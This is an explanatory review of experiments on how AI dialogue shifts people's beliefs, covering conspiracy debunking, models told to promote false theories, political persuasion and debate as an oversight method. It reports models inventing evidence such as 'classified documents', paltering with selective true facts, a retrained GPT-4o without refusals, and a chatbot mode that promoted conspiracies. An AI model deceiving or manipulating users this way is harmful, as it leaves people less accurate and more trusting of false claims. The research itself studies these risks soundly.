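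These results fit the earlier experiment with printed arguments, in which students with a wrong answer to a maths problem often switched after reading one good argument from a stranger. People can follow an argument without discussing it. Discussion may have helped groups so much in the puzzle experiments because it got the right argument to people who had not heard it. A language model can often produce that argument in its first reply.

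### Being heard once

The single message was still a kind of reply, because in it the model answered the reasons participants had given for their belief. Before reading it, they had described their theory, explained in writing what had convinced them, and said whether the AI's summary of their view was accurate. The researchers had in effect removed everything after the first exchange, so the experiment does not rule out that being heard once contributes to the effect.

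Writing down their reasons is not enough by itself to change people's views, because those who then chatted about pets or firefighters had also done this, and their views barely changed. A sympathetic response is not enough either, because the version without facts built as much rapport as the standard dialogue but changed views little. Evidence might still work better on someone who has just explained their view and sees that the answer addresses it. Testing that would require a message with equally good evidence, written without seeing the person's reasons, and neither experiment included one.

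Other studies have compared AI dialogues with texts that aren't tailored to the reader. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. One group discussed their most strongly held myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three rounds, another read a textbook-style passage about theirs, and a third had an unrelated chat. The dialogue lowered belief more than the passage did, both immediately and 10 days later. After two months the dialogue and passage groups had converged, and both still believed their myths less than the third group did.

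The dialogue's early lead could have come from the exchange, the tailoring or the more direct approach to the myth. The passage dealt with the right myth but not with the reader's reasons for believing it. The dialogue's lead did not last. The 2024 experiment found that debunking effects persisted for two months, but it had no group that read a text, so it could not show that a conversation is needed to make a correction last. *Just the Facts* cannot show this either, because its participants gave their final ratings straight after the message or dialogue.

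Participants in Corbett and Tangen's experiment found both kinds of chat more engaging than the passage, including the chat that had nothing to do with their myth. Engagement alone evidently doesn't correct people's beliefs, but outside an experiment it may determine whether they read the correction at all.

A chatbot with prewritten answers showed no such advantage over text. In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) gave people arguments for the safety of genetically modified food, with rebuttals of the most common objections. Some participants used a chatbot to pick the objections that mattered to them, while others saw all the arguments and rebuttals at once. Attitudes became much more positive in both groups, with no evidence that the chatbot persuaded people more. Hugo Mercier, whose theory gives the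 best reason to expect discussion to help, was one of the researchers.

In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, however, the dialogue lowered confidence more than a list of sourced facts did. This may be because a list can cover the familiar objections to modified food, whereas people who suspect a plot behind a recent shooting may each have noticed something different. If so, a message has to address the reader's own reasons when those reasons vary, but the reader may not need to reply. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

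### Reading a correct answer without arguing

Most questions people ask an assistant are less charged than these, and people often read one answer and move on. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, studied that situation with 304 American adults. Each participant judged 12 factual claims on a slider from "certainly false" to "certainly true", with no neutral midpoint. After each judgment they read a prewritten AI answer to a related question, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and then judged the claim again. They could not reply or look anything up. The AI's answer was always correct, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

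Reading one answer raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 80.0%, cutting wrong judgments by a little under half.

The design leaves some doubt about the exact size of the gain. No group judged the claims twice without seeing an answer, though a second look alone probably wouldn't raise accuracy by 17 points. The researchers also excluded ten people who scored below 50% on the factual claims. Because the AI was always right, this probably inflated the gain by removing people who had ignored or misread it. But excluding only ten people can't have raised the average by more than two or three points.

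Participants also misread which side the AI was on in about one in ten trials, counting both the factual claims and the opinions they judged. The answers gave the relevant fact and left the reader to work out whether the claim was true. In a conversation, the reader could have asked, "So is the claim true or false?" That question might have prevented some of the remaining errors without any dispute, though we can't tell from the experiment how many.

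The wording of the answers also affected how far people moved. Wu and colleagues wrote hedged, neutral and emphatic versions with the same content. Across facts and opinions, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged answer, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. People were also more likely to change sides when answers had more facts, figures and sources. So for the factual claims, equally correct answers improved people's accuracy by different amounts depending on how the AI phrased them.

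The gain in accuracy on factual claims depended largely on the AI being right, as the results for opinions show. The opinions came from an online debating forum and had no correct answer. The AI's comment supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it the other half, so agreement with the AI started at 50%. It rose to 65.2% after participants read the comment, almost as large an increase as the gain in accuracy. If the AI's factual answers had been wrong, the same tendency to move towards what they read would probably have made people less accurate.

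### The assistant was right by construction

In all these experiments, the AI always or nearly always argued for the correct side. Wu and colleagues used only correct answers. Corbett and Tangen chose statements that psychologists had already shown to be myths. In the conspiracy experiments, participants chose their own theories, but most were false, so the model usually had the better case.

In *Just the Facts*, a language model with web search rated how true each participant's theory was. It rated 70% of the theories in the first experiment and 73% in the second as false or mostly false, and 8% and 10% as plausible or mostly true. The rest were mixed or too vague to check. The debunking model was instructed to argue against every theory, so a participant with a plausible theory may have become less accurate by losing confidence in it.

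The evidence may have limited this damage. In the first experiment, the standard dialogue lowered confidence by 13.4 points among people with false or mostly false theories, compared with 11.0 points among all participants on the same adjusted measure, so confidence in theories with more truth in them must have fallen less. Across both experiments, belief in a faked moon landing fell by about 21 points and belief in a government role in 9/11 by about 18. Belief did not fall among the 17 people whose theories concerned MK Ultra, a real CIA programme. These comparisons between topics lack a control group, and 17 people is very few, but they suggest that a model instructed to persuade does better when the facts support its case.

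None of this tests whether a good objection can correct the assistant. Even in the version presented as a debate, where participants read that they and the AI would each try to persuade the other, the model had the same instructions as before, to talk the person out of the theory. A participant could raise a sound objection in every round and still have no prospect of winning, and the researchers measured only how much the participant's belief changed.

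A static message stays the same when a reader challenges it, whether the reader is right or wrong. The reader can't pressure it into dropping a correct answer, but can't get a mistake corrected either. In the earlier example, an assistant that never changed its answer would stay at 80% accuracy, while the selective one reached 90%.

In the debunking experiments, users were rarely right, so their objections could correct almost nothing, and removing the chance to reply made little difference. The estimate that one message keeps 79% of the effect applies to that situation. When the assistant is wrong, a reader who can't reply can't get the mistake corrected, and how much they lose depends on how the assistant would have responded.

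## The same dialogues used to spread false beliefs

Debunking dialogues seem to work mainly because a language model can supply facts relevant to a person's own reasons for a belief. If a model can do this for any conclusion, arguing with it may leave people better or worse informed, depending on which side it is told to take. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, in which a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory.

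### The same theories, argued both ways

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 on the 0–100 confidence scale, then randomly assigned half of them to a model that promoted the theory and half to one that debunked it. Starting near the middle left room for people's confidence to rise or fall. It also avoided comparing the effect of debunking on believers with the effect of promotion on sceptics, since the two groups differ in many other ways.

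In three of the experiments, the model promoting the false belief had instructions to build the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert and persist if the participant pushed it off topic. The debunking model had the same instructions for arguing against the belief. Both sets of instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the safety research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to stop refusing requests. The second used the standard GPT-4o. The third did too, but with instructions to use only accurate claims in its arguments.

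| Experiment | Participants | Rise in belief when the model promoted the theory (95% interval) | Fall in belief when it debunked the theory (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 13.7 points (12.3 to 15.1) | 12.1 points (10.2 to 14.2) |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 (10.4 to 13.5) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 818 | 4.8 (2.8 to 6.9) | 11.2 (9.0 to 13.5) |

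In each of the first two experiments, people who started out equally unsure ended up about 25 points apart, depending only on which model they got. The standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the retrained one, so OpenAI's safeguards made no visible difference.

One participant in the first experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model described "classified documents" and laboratory findings of barium and aluminium in the air. The participant never disputed any of this, and their confidence rose to 99%. By the end, they wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power.

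People also liked the promoting model better. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after a promoting conversation and by 0.37 after a debunking one. Participants rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and its tone as more collaborative, and said it gave them more new information. They rated the two models about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a debunking model had to contradict them while a promoting model partly agreed with them. Whatever the reason, satisfaction and trust would have been poor guides to which conversation had left people more accurate.

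After the final ratings, the researchers told everyone in the promoting group that the AI had probably given them false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, ending a few points below its level before the first conversation.

This is good evidence that a false belief acquired from an AI can be corrected soon after it forms. But participants received the correction within minutes, along with an admission of deception and a rebuttal written with access to the first model's instructions. Few people misled outside an experiment get a correction like that. Because the researchers rightly corrected everyone before they left, the experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction.

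### Whether the truth had an advantage

If people can tell good arguments from bad ones, a model should persuade them of true claims more easily than false ones. The size of that difference is the *truth advantage*. When the model was free to invent evidence, the average shift in belief was slightly larger for the conspiracy theories in the first experiment and slightly larger for the debunking in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant.

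In the first experiment, debunking produced more large shifts than promotion did, a difference the averages don't show. In the debunking group, 16% of people changed their rating by 40 points or more in the intended direction, compared with 8% in the promoting group. Promotion more often produced small shifts. It persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking persuaded a smaller number to largely abandon theirs.

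Some of this difference may come from the scale. The debunking group began at an average of 55, so slightly more people had room to fall 40 points than to rise 40. That seems unlikely to explain a twofold difference by itself, but it weakens the evidence for a truth advantage.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. Debunking affected these posts more than promotion did. The effect of a conversation on other people's beliefs may therefore favour the truth more than the average ratings suggest. However, the main analysis included everyone assigned to a promoting model, even if the model refused to promote anything, so refusals may explain part of the gap.

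The labels "true" and "false" are also approximate. Participants chose their own theories, and the topics included the idea that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which is far more credible than a faked moon landing. Someone who came to believe more strongly in a laboratory origin did not clearly become less accurate. But the pattern also held for much less plausible claims. Belief that 9/11 was an inside job rose by 19 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 26 when the AI debunked it, although only 43 people discussed it.

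True claims may have less of an advantage over false ones when the topic is a conspiracy theory, because participants can't check the relevant documents and events during a chat. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) looks for that advantage in reasoning questions, where people can at least try to work out the answer themselves.

### Telling the model to be accurate

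In the third experiment, the model no longer had permission to invent evidence and was instructed that it "must always use accurate and truthful arguments". Debunking worked about as well as before, but promotion raised belief by only 4.8 points, well under half the effect in the second experiment.

There were two reasons for the drop. In about 15% of promoting conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory. It often started to, then turned against the theory as it set out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than before. The reported figures imply that belief rose by roughly 8 points in those conversations, so each reason accounts for about half of the drop.

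The researchers ran the third experiment separately and classed its results as exploratory. Its participants were also about ten years younger on average than those in the second, so the two experiments aren't cleanly comparable. But if the younger participants had simply been harder to persuade, they should have resisted debunking too, and they didn't. Within the third experiment, where assignment was random, promotion clearly had less effect than debunking.

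Accurate claims can still mislead. An automated fact-checker scored the promoting model's claims at 70 out of 100 on average in the first experiment, 77 in the second and 90 in the third, where they were practically as accurate as the debunking model's. The promoting model still raised belief, picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would have explained them, a practice known as *paltering*. Even in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment. A fact-checker examining those claims one at a time would find little to object to.

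The fourth experiment tested a different safeguard, the training that developers give their models before release. It used four newer models with their standard settings: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4. The instructions again allowed invented evidence. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theory, although GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had readily followed the same instructions. GPT-5.2 also debunked conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*, so its refusal to argue for them doesn't reflect a general inability to persuade.

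### More persuasive and less accurate

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers told models to deceive. A model might also become less accurate when someone only tries to make it more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

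In two of the three experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. A single message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, compared with 79% in *Just the Facts*. This sample was large enough to rule out chance as the reason for the gap between message and conversation.

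As in *Just the Facts*, the extra effect may come from the additional facts in a conversation rather than the chance to reply. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between single messages and conversations, but it included only four conversational comparisons, and it measured how persuasive models were compared with humans.

The number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of how much it changed people's opinions. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's values. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. But the additional claims were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other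 instructions.

Other ways of making models more persuasive usually also made their claims less accurate. In the table below, a claim counts as accurate if a model with web search scored it above 50 out of 100. These scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |
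| Open models that generate several replies and send the one predicted to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B told to use made-up information, not just information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive options they tested. Such a model would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average model in the study, and 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

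The last row of the table suggests that the falsehoods did not make the models persuasive. Telling Llama to make things up gave it no advantage, and across the whole study, false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which banning false claims made the AI much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The subjects may explain the difference. Most political issues have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a persuader doesn't need to lie. Someone promoting a false theory has fewer true facts to use and gains more from inventing some. The test with Llama was also weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

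Most political questions have no correct answer, so a person who moved 10 points had not necessarily become less accurate. The study measured agreement with the position and did not test whether participants believed the false claims they had read. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on agreement remained.

### Whether arguing back protects people

A misleading AI may be less dangerous in conversation than in print, because someone who suspects a false claim can challenge it. Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning gives this idea some support.

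The experiments give little reason to rely on arguing back as protection against false beliefs. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments could argue with the model, but when the model promoting the conspiracy was free to invent evidence, it changed people's beliefs as much as the debunking model did. In the political experiments, people who could reply were persuaded more than people who could only read. Neither result is a direct test, because the conspiracy experiments had no group that only read a message and the political experiments did not concern false beliefs. None of these studies ran the ideal experiment, which would present the same false case once as a text and once as a conversation.

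Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used questions with known answers. They paid people for correct answers to a quiz of ten two-option questions, which covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted live with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

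People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. The 15-point drop with a misleading model happened even though people had been warned, had a financial reason to be careful and could question their partner.

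Compared with people working alone, Claude's honest arguments corrected about two in five of the answers that would have been wrong, and its misleading arguments spoiled about one in five of those that would have been right. But there were more than twice as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct, so the misleading arguments did slightly more harm than the honest ones did good. Across honest and misleading dialogues together, people who talked to Claude answered about 69% of questions correctly, no better than people working alone.

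With each question, quiz takers also became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to choose a wrong answer that Claude argued for, but not clearly less likely to choose a right one. This selective distrust is desirable, but it developed slowly. If the decline was steady, people were still choosing the wrong answer about 39% of the time by the tenth question, compared with about 30% for people working alone.

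The chance to object probably helps so little for several reasons. People use it only if they already doubt something, and the participant who discussed chemical spraying never did. In the conspiracy experiments, participants also wrote far less than the model, about 120 words in a whole conversation compared with an average of 820 to 2,580, depending on the experiment. A person who does object still depends on the same model for the answer, so if they object that there's no evidence, a model with permission to invent evidence can supply some.

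Consulting a second source would be more useful than questioning the same one again. Liu and colleagues banned web searches during the quiz, so people could check Claude's claims only against their own knowledge. The conversations that corrected false conspiracy beliefs did include a second source, a separate model instructed to find the first one's errors.

### Assistants that nobody has told to mislead

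The misleading models were following instructions. Developers rarely instruct the assistants they release to promote conspiracy theories or wrong quiz answers, so these experiments arguably measure how much a model can mislead people, not how much it usually does.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) supports this reply. In the study, 1,147 people in Britain rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They then researched two of these topics, using either an ordinary chatbot or an internet search engine, and rated the statements again. Both methods strengthened belief in the true statements and weakened belief in the false ones, by almost exactly the same amount.

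In another experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already thought or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made people's beliefs less accurate than the standard model did. These instructions were milder than the one in the conspiracy experiments, which explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. The participants also had a research task and may have spent the conversation asking for facts, which would have given the model fewer chances to argue for a side.

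*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. These voters are not using an assistant whose developer wants it to be accurate. A refusal by GPT-5.2 doesn't protect them, because whoever runs the operation can choose another model. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that can run on a laptop and made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

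An assistant can also promote false claims without being told to deceive. Researchers at QUT, an Australian university, audited chatbots from 2024 and found strong safeguards against conspiracy theories involving race or antisemitism but weaker ones against other conspiracy theories. Grok's "Fun Mode" performed worst. It called conspiracy theories "a more entertaining answer" and offered to make pictures of them. Those models are now out of date, but any assistant could do the same if its developer values entertainment or agreement above accuracy.

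## Questioning an adviser who may be right or wrong

People who consult an assistant usually don't know whether its answer is right, but they can question it. An assistant that is wrong might run out of good replies sooner than one that is right. If so, questioning it would help people judge the answer even if they couldn't look anything up.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments on this with about 1,050 people. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Many of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. One is which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it also moves forwards). Students in the first two experiments got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

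Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but did not tell them that it had been assigned an answer. A typical conversation had about six messages and lasted just over a minute.

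In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, so the researchers could see how readily people followed an adviser with that track record.

### With and without the right answers

The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each question. For each student, the researchers chose a fifth question that the student had been unsure about. Average confidence was 21%, and about half the students had answered correctly. After the conversation, 79% of the students chose the adviser's answer. The researchers estimated that only 40% of unsure people would have switched without hearing any argument.

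Students' accuracy on the fifth question went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. They knew at first that they were close to guessing, but they became fairly sure of their answers without becoming more accurate.

The adviser won 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the adviser were right in half of 100 such conversations, the calculation used earlier for challenges gives 38 wrong answers corrected and 41 right answers changed to wrong ones.

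In Experiment 2, another 128 students went through the same procedure but never saw the correct answers. The adviser's record then made no difference to how often students went with its answer to the fifth question.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Persuaded on the fifth, correct answers shown | Persuaded on the fifth, no answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
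| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

These two experiments ran at different times, so their students might have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 removed that doubt by randomizing which students saw the correct answers, and the pattern was the same.

Feedback from outside the conversation clearly helped, but less than it could have. When a question has only two options, anyone who realises that an adviser is always wrong can answer correctly by choosing the other option. Students who had seen the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them still followed it on the fifth question. They were about as likely to attribute its errors to honest mistakes as to instructions to mislead them.

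Students who saw no answers said that the always-right adviser had been wrong less often than the others, but they didn't follow it any more often on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer when an adviser objects, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

In some earlier experiments with human advisers, people learned how good an adviser was without seeing the correct answers. In one, the advice was a date, such as the year of a historical event, and a wildly wrong date is a clue that the adviser is unreliable. Advice on a choice between two options doesn't provide that clue, and a fluent explanation can make the wrong option sound reasonable.

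The students in Experiment 1 also got better feedback than most people get. It came immediately, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Someone who takes career advice from an assistant may wait years to see the result, and even then can't be sure the advice caused it.

### Arguing against a confident, correct answer

The students in the first two experiments were easy to persuade on the fifth question partly because they had no firm opinion about it. In Experiment 3, which had 420 participants, each person's fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so anyone it persuaded became less accurate.

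About half the participants had conversations as before. The others saw only a one-line hint that presented an answer as correct, with no reason and no chance to reply. After the hint, 17% of people gave up their correct answer, compared with 42% after the conversation.

That makes conversation look worse than a hint, but the pattern is different in the first four questions. The table covers participants who saw no correct answers, and only the questions on which the adviser disagreed with them.

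| First four questions, no answers shown | Persuaded when the adviser was right | Persuaded when the adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Bare hint | 25% | 32% |

Conversations persuaded more people than hints did, by 56 points when the adviser was right and 16 points when the adviser was wrong. The adviser was never right on the fifth question, so persuasion only made participants less accurate there. At the rates in the table, an adviser who is right in half of all disagreements would raise accuracy by about 16 points with conversations and lower it by about 4 with hints.

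Based on the same rates, conversation leaves people more accurate than hints do if the adviser is right in more than about 22% of disagreements, and more accurate than they were on their own if it is right in more than about 37%. People can therefore gain accuracy by arguing with a usually reliable adviser, but would do better with the hint if the adviser is a persistent deceiver.

The comparison does not show that the chance to reply made the difference, because the hint also gave no reasons. In the debunking experiments, a single message with reasons had most of the effect of a dialogue, but Experiment 3 included no such message.

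### Separating the truth from the adviser's record

The gap between 81% and 48% may also reflect lost trust in the adviser. On the first four questions of Experiment 3, each adviser was either always right or always wrong. By the fourth question, people with an always-wrong adviser had already heard it argue for three wrong answers, so they might have resisted whatever it argued for.

The results on the fifth question count against this explanation. Among people who saw no correct answers, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% and the always-right one 38%, a difference within the range of chance. If people had lost trust in the always-wrong adviser, it should have persuaded fewer of them than the always-right one. In Experiment 2, right answers also had a large advantage on the first question (88% against 54%), before the adviser had any record. But in Experiment 3 the gap on the first question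 was only 65% against 59%, and it grew over the next three questions, as it would if people were becoming more distrustful.

A cleaner test uses only conversations in which people could not tell from the adviser's record whether it was right this time. Jones and colleagues pooled the first questions from all four experiments with the last questions from the three that randomly varied whether the adviser was right. In these 677 disagreements with an AI, the adviser won 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, a real but modest advantage for the truth.

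The advantage also depended heavily on how confident people had been in their original answer. The researchers estimated it at about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The increase came from people who were right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the adviser's estimated success rate against them fell from 82% to 60%, compared with a fall from 83% to 77% against people who were wrong.

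Perhaps people who are confidently right tend to know something, such as a physical law or a similar puzzle, that they can check the adviser's argument against, while people who are confidently wrong mostly have a strong hunch. The experiments didn't measure this, but it would explain why truth had no advantage on the last question of Experiments 1 and 2, which the researchers had picked because the students were unsure about it.

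Unfortunately, people mostly ask for advice when they are unsure, and they can't use their own confidence to tell which group they belong to. Across the quiz, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Part of the advantage came from the model conceding. It conceded in 8% of conversations when it had to argue for a wrong answer, but in only one of 1,467 when it had to argue for a right one. Almost half of the concessions were on a question that asked when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, and a model told to argue for day 5 often contradicted itself. When conversations with concessions are excluded, the advantage in the pooled data shrinks to 81% against 73% and just misses statistical significance.

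But leaving them out may discard some cases where arguing worked. When the model defended a wrong answer, it conceded 11% of the time to people who had initially disagreed with it and 2.6% of the time to people who had initially agreed. Some of those people had probably raised an objection that the model couldn't answer. The model had been instructed never to change sides, so an adviser without that instruction might have conceded more often.

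### Human and AI advisers

The 263 adults in Experiment 4 were recruited online and discussed five questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, who had instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone saw the correct answers during the experiment. Participants had been confident in their original answers to all five questions, and half of those answers were wrong.

| Persuaded on the last question | AI adviser | Human adviser |
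|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 78% | 65% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 63% | 33% |
| Adviser had been right on all four earlier questions | 90% | 51% |
| Adviser had been right on two of them | 55% | 45% |

With AI and human advisers combined, accuracy on the last question rose from 50% to 61%. It rose from 50% to 69% on the first four questions, but the adviser was right about three times in four on those. Based on the rates in the table, accuracy on the last question was about 58% after talking to the AI and 66% after talking to a human. The human advisers corrected fewer errors than the AI but talked far fewer people out of right answers. The truth advantage was clear for human advisers and borderline for the AI, but the difference between them could be due to chance, so it is uncertain which ranks higher.

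The human advisers seem to have been poor liars. When they had to argue against their own answer, they won 74% of the time if the assigned answer was right and 26% if it was wrong. When they argued for their own answer, they won 56% of the time if it was right and 43% if it was wrong. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, while the human advisers conceded in 6% of theirs.

A good track record helped the AI a great deal but barely helped the human advisers. One reason may be that humans assigned to defend the correct answer often explained it badly, so they earned little credit when it turned out to be right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended a true answer, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

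The AI was also much more persuasive than the human advisers on the first question, before anyone knew how reliable the adviser was. It persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, compared with 50% for the humans. People tended to trust the AI from the start and to lose that trust when they saw it fail, whereas the researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to trust the adviser more as it proved reliable. A perfect record was therefore risky, because 90% of people whose AI had made no mistakes followed its advice on the last question, when the adviser was as likely to be wrong as right whatever its record.

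### Questioning one expert or hearing two

AI researchers had already studied a similar situation while working on *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. One proposal, from 2018, is debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either of them decides who is right. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which the person questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

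*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested both formats at New York University, using questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. The experts had the full text and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges questioned the experts, stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, and decided when to end the session, after which they learned the correct answer. Most of the human experts were members of the university's debating team, and GPT-4 replaced them in some sessions.

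*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories, with GPT-4 Turbo as the expert. The 21 human judges trained beforehand but got no feedback during the test.

| Experts | Judges without help | One expert, questioned by the judge | Two experts in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
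| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The 50% in the table is an estimate, because the judges in the 2023 study could rarely favour either answer before a session began. The study also added its formats one at a time over several months, as its participants changed, so its comparisons are less reliable than those of a randomised experiment.

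Debate did better than a single expert in two of the three rows, but the middle column is more relevant here because it shows that judges who questioned one expert became much more accurate, even though that expert was wrong half the time. The students in Experiment 1 faced an adviser with the same odds on the last question and did not become more accurate.

The genuine quotations are the most likely reason. An expert could choose misleading passages but couldn't invent any, so the judge had some evidence that didn't depend on the expert's honesty. Khan and colleagues expected that without the quotations, a dishonest expert could make up another version of the story. When they removed the quotations in a test with AI judges, accuracy fell. Their human judges also did well without feedback after each question, so people may need feedback less when they can check the evidence and have practised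 the task.

Other differences could have contributed. The 2023 judges often played the expert in other sessions, so they knew the expert might be lying. They also had a score to maximise and took about four rounds over each consultancy, whereas the students had no reward for being right and spent about a minute on each conversation.

The judges' accuracy also depended on how skilled the deception was. Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving them that they were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), probably because catching it in a bad lie showed them that its answer was wrong. In Experiment 4, the AI was better at deceiving than its human opponents, but the model was much newer and the humans were weaker, since they were ordinary survey participants rather than competitive debaters.

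To test where this trend might lead, Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments and used AI models as the judges. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, because the selection helped dishonest consultants most. In debates, where each side faced an opponent, greater persuasiveness made the judges more accurate because the side defending the correct answer gained more from it.

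### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, repeated the comparison with claims about Covid-19, which people are more likely to have strong feelings about than an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether each claim was true, questioned one or two GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, and decided again.

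Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with a single adviser. The single-adviser results show how people can judge arguments fairly well and still become less accurate by listening to them. When the adviser disagreed with the judge, it persuaded the judge 75% of the time if it was right and 51% if it was wrong. Accuracy in those sessions still fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, because most of the judges had been right at first. The adviser was therefore wrong in 140 of the sessions and right in only 83.

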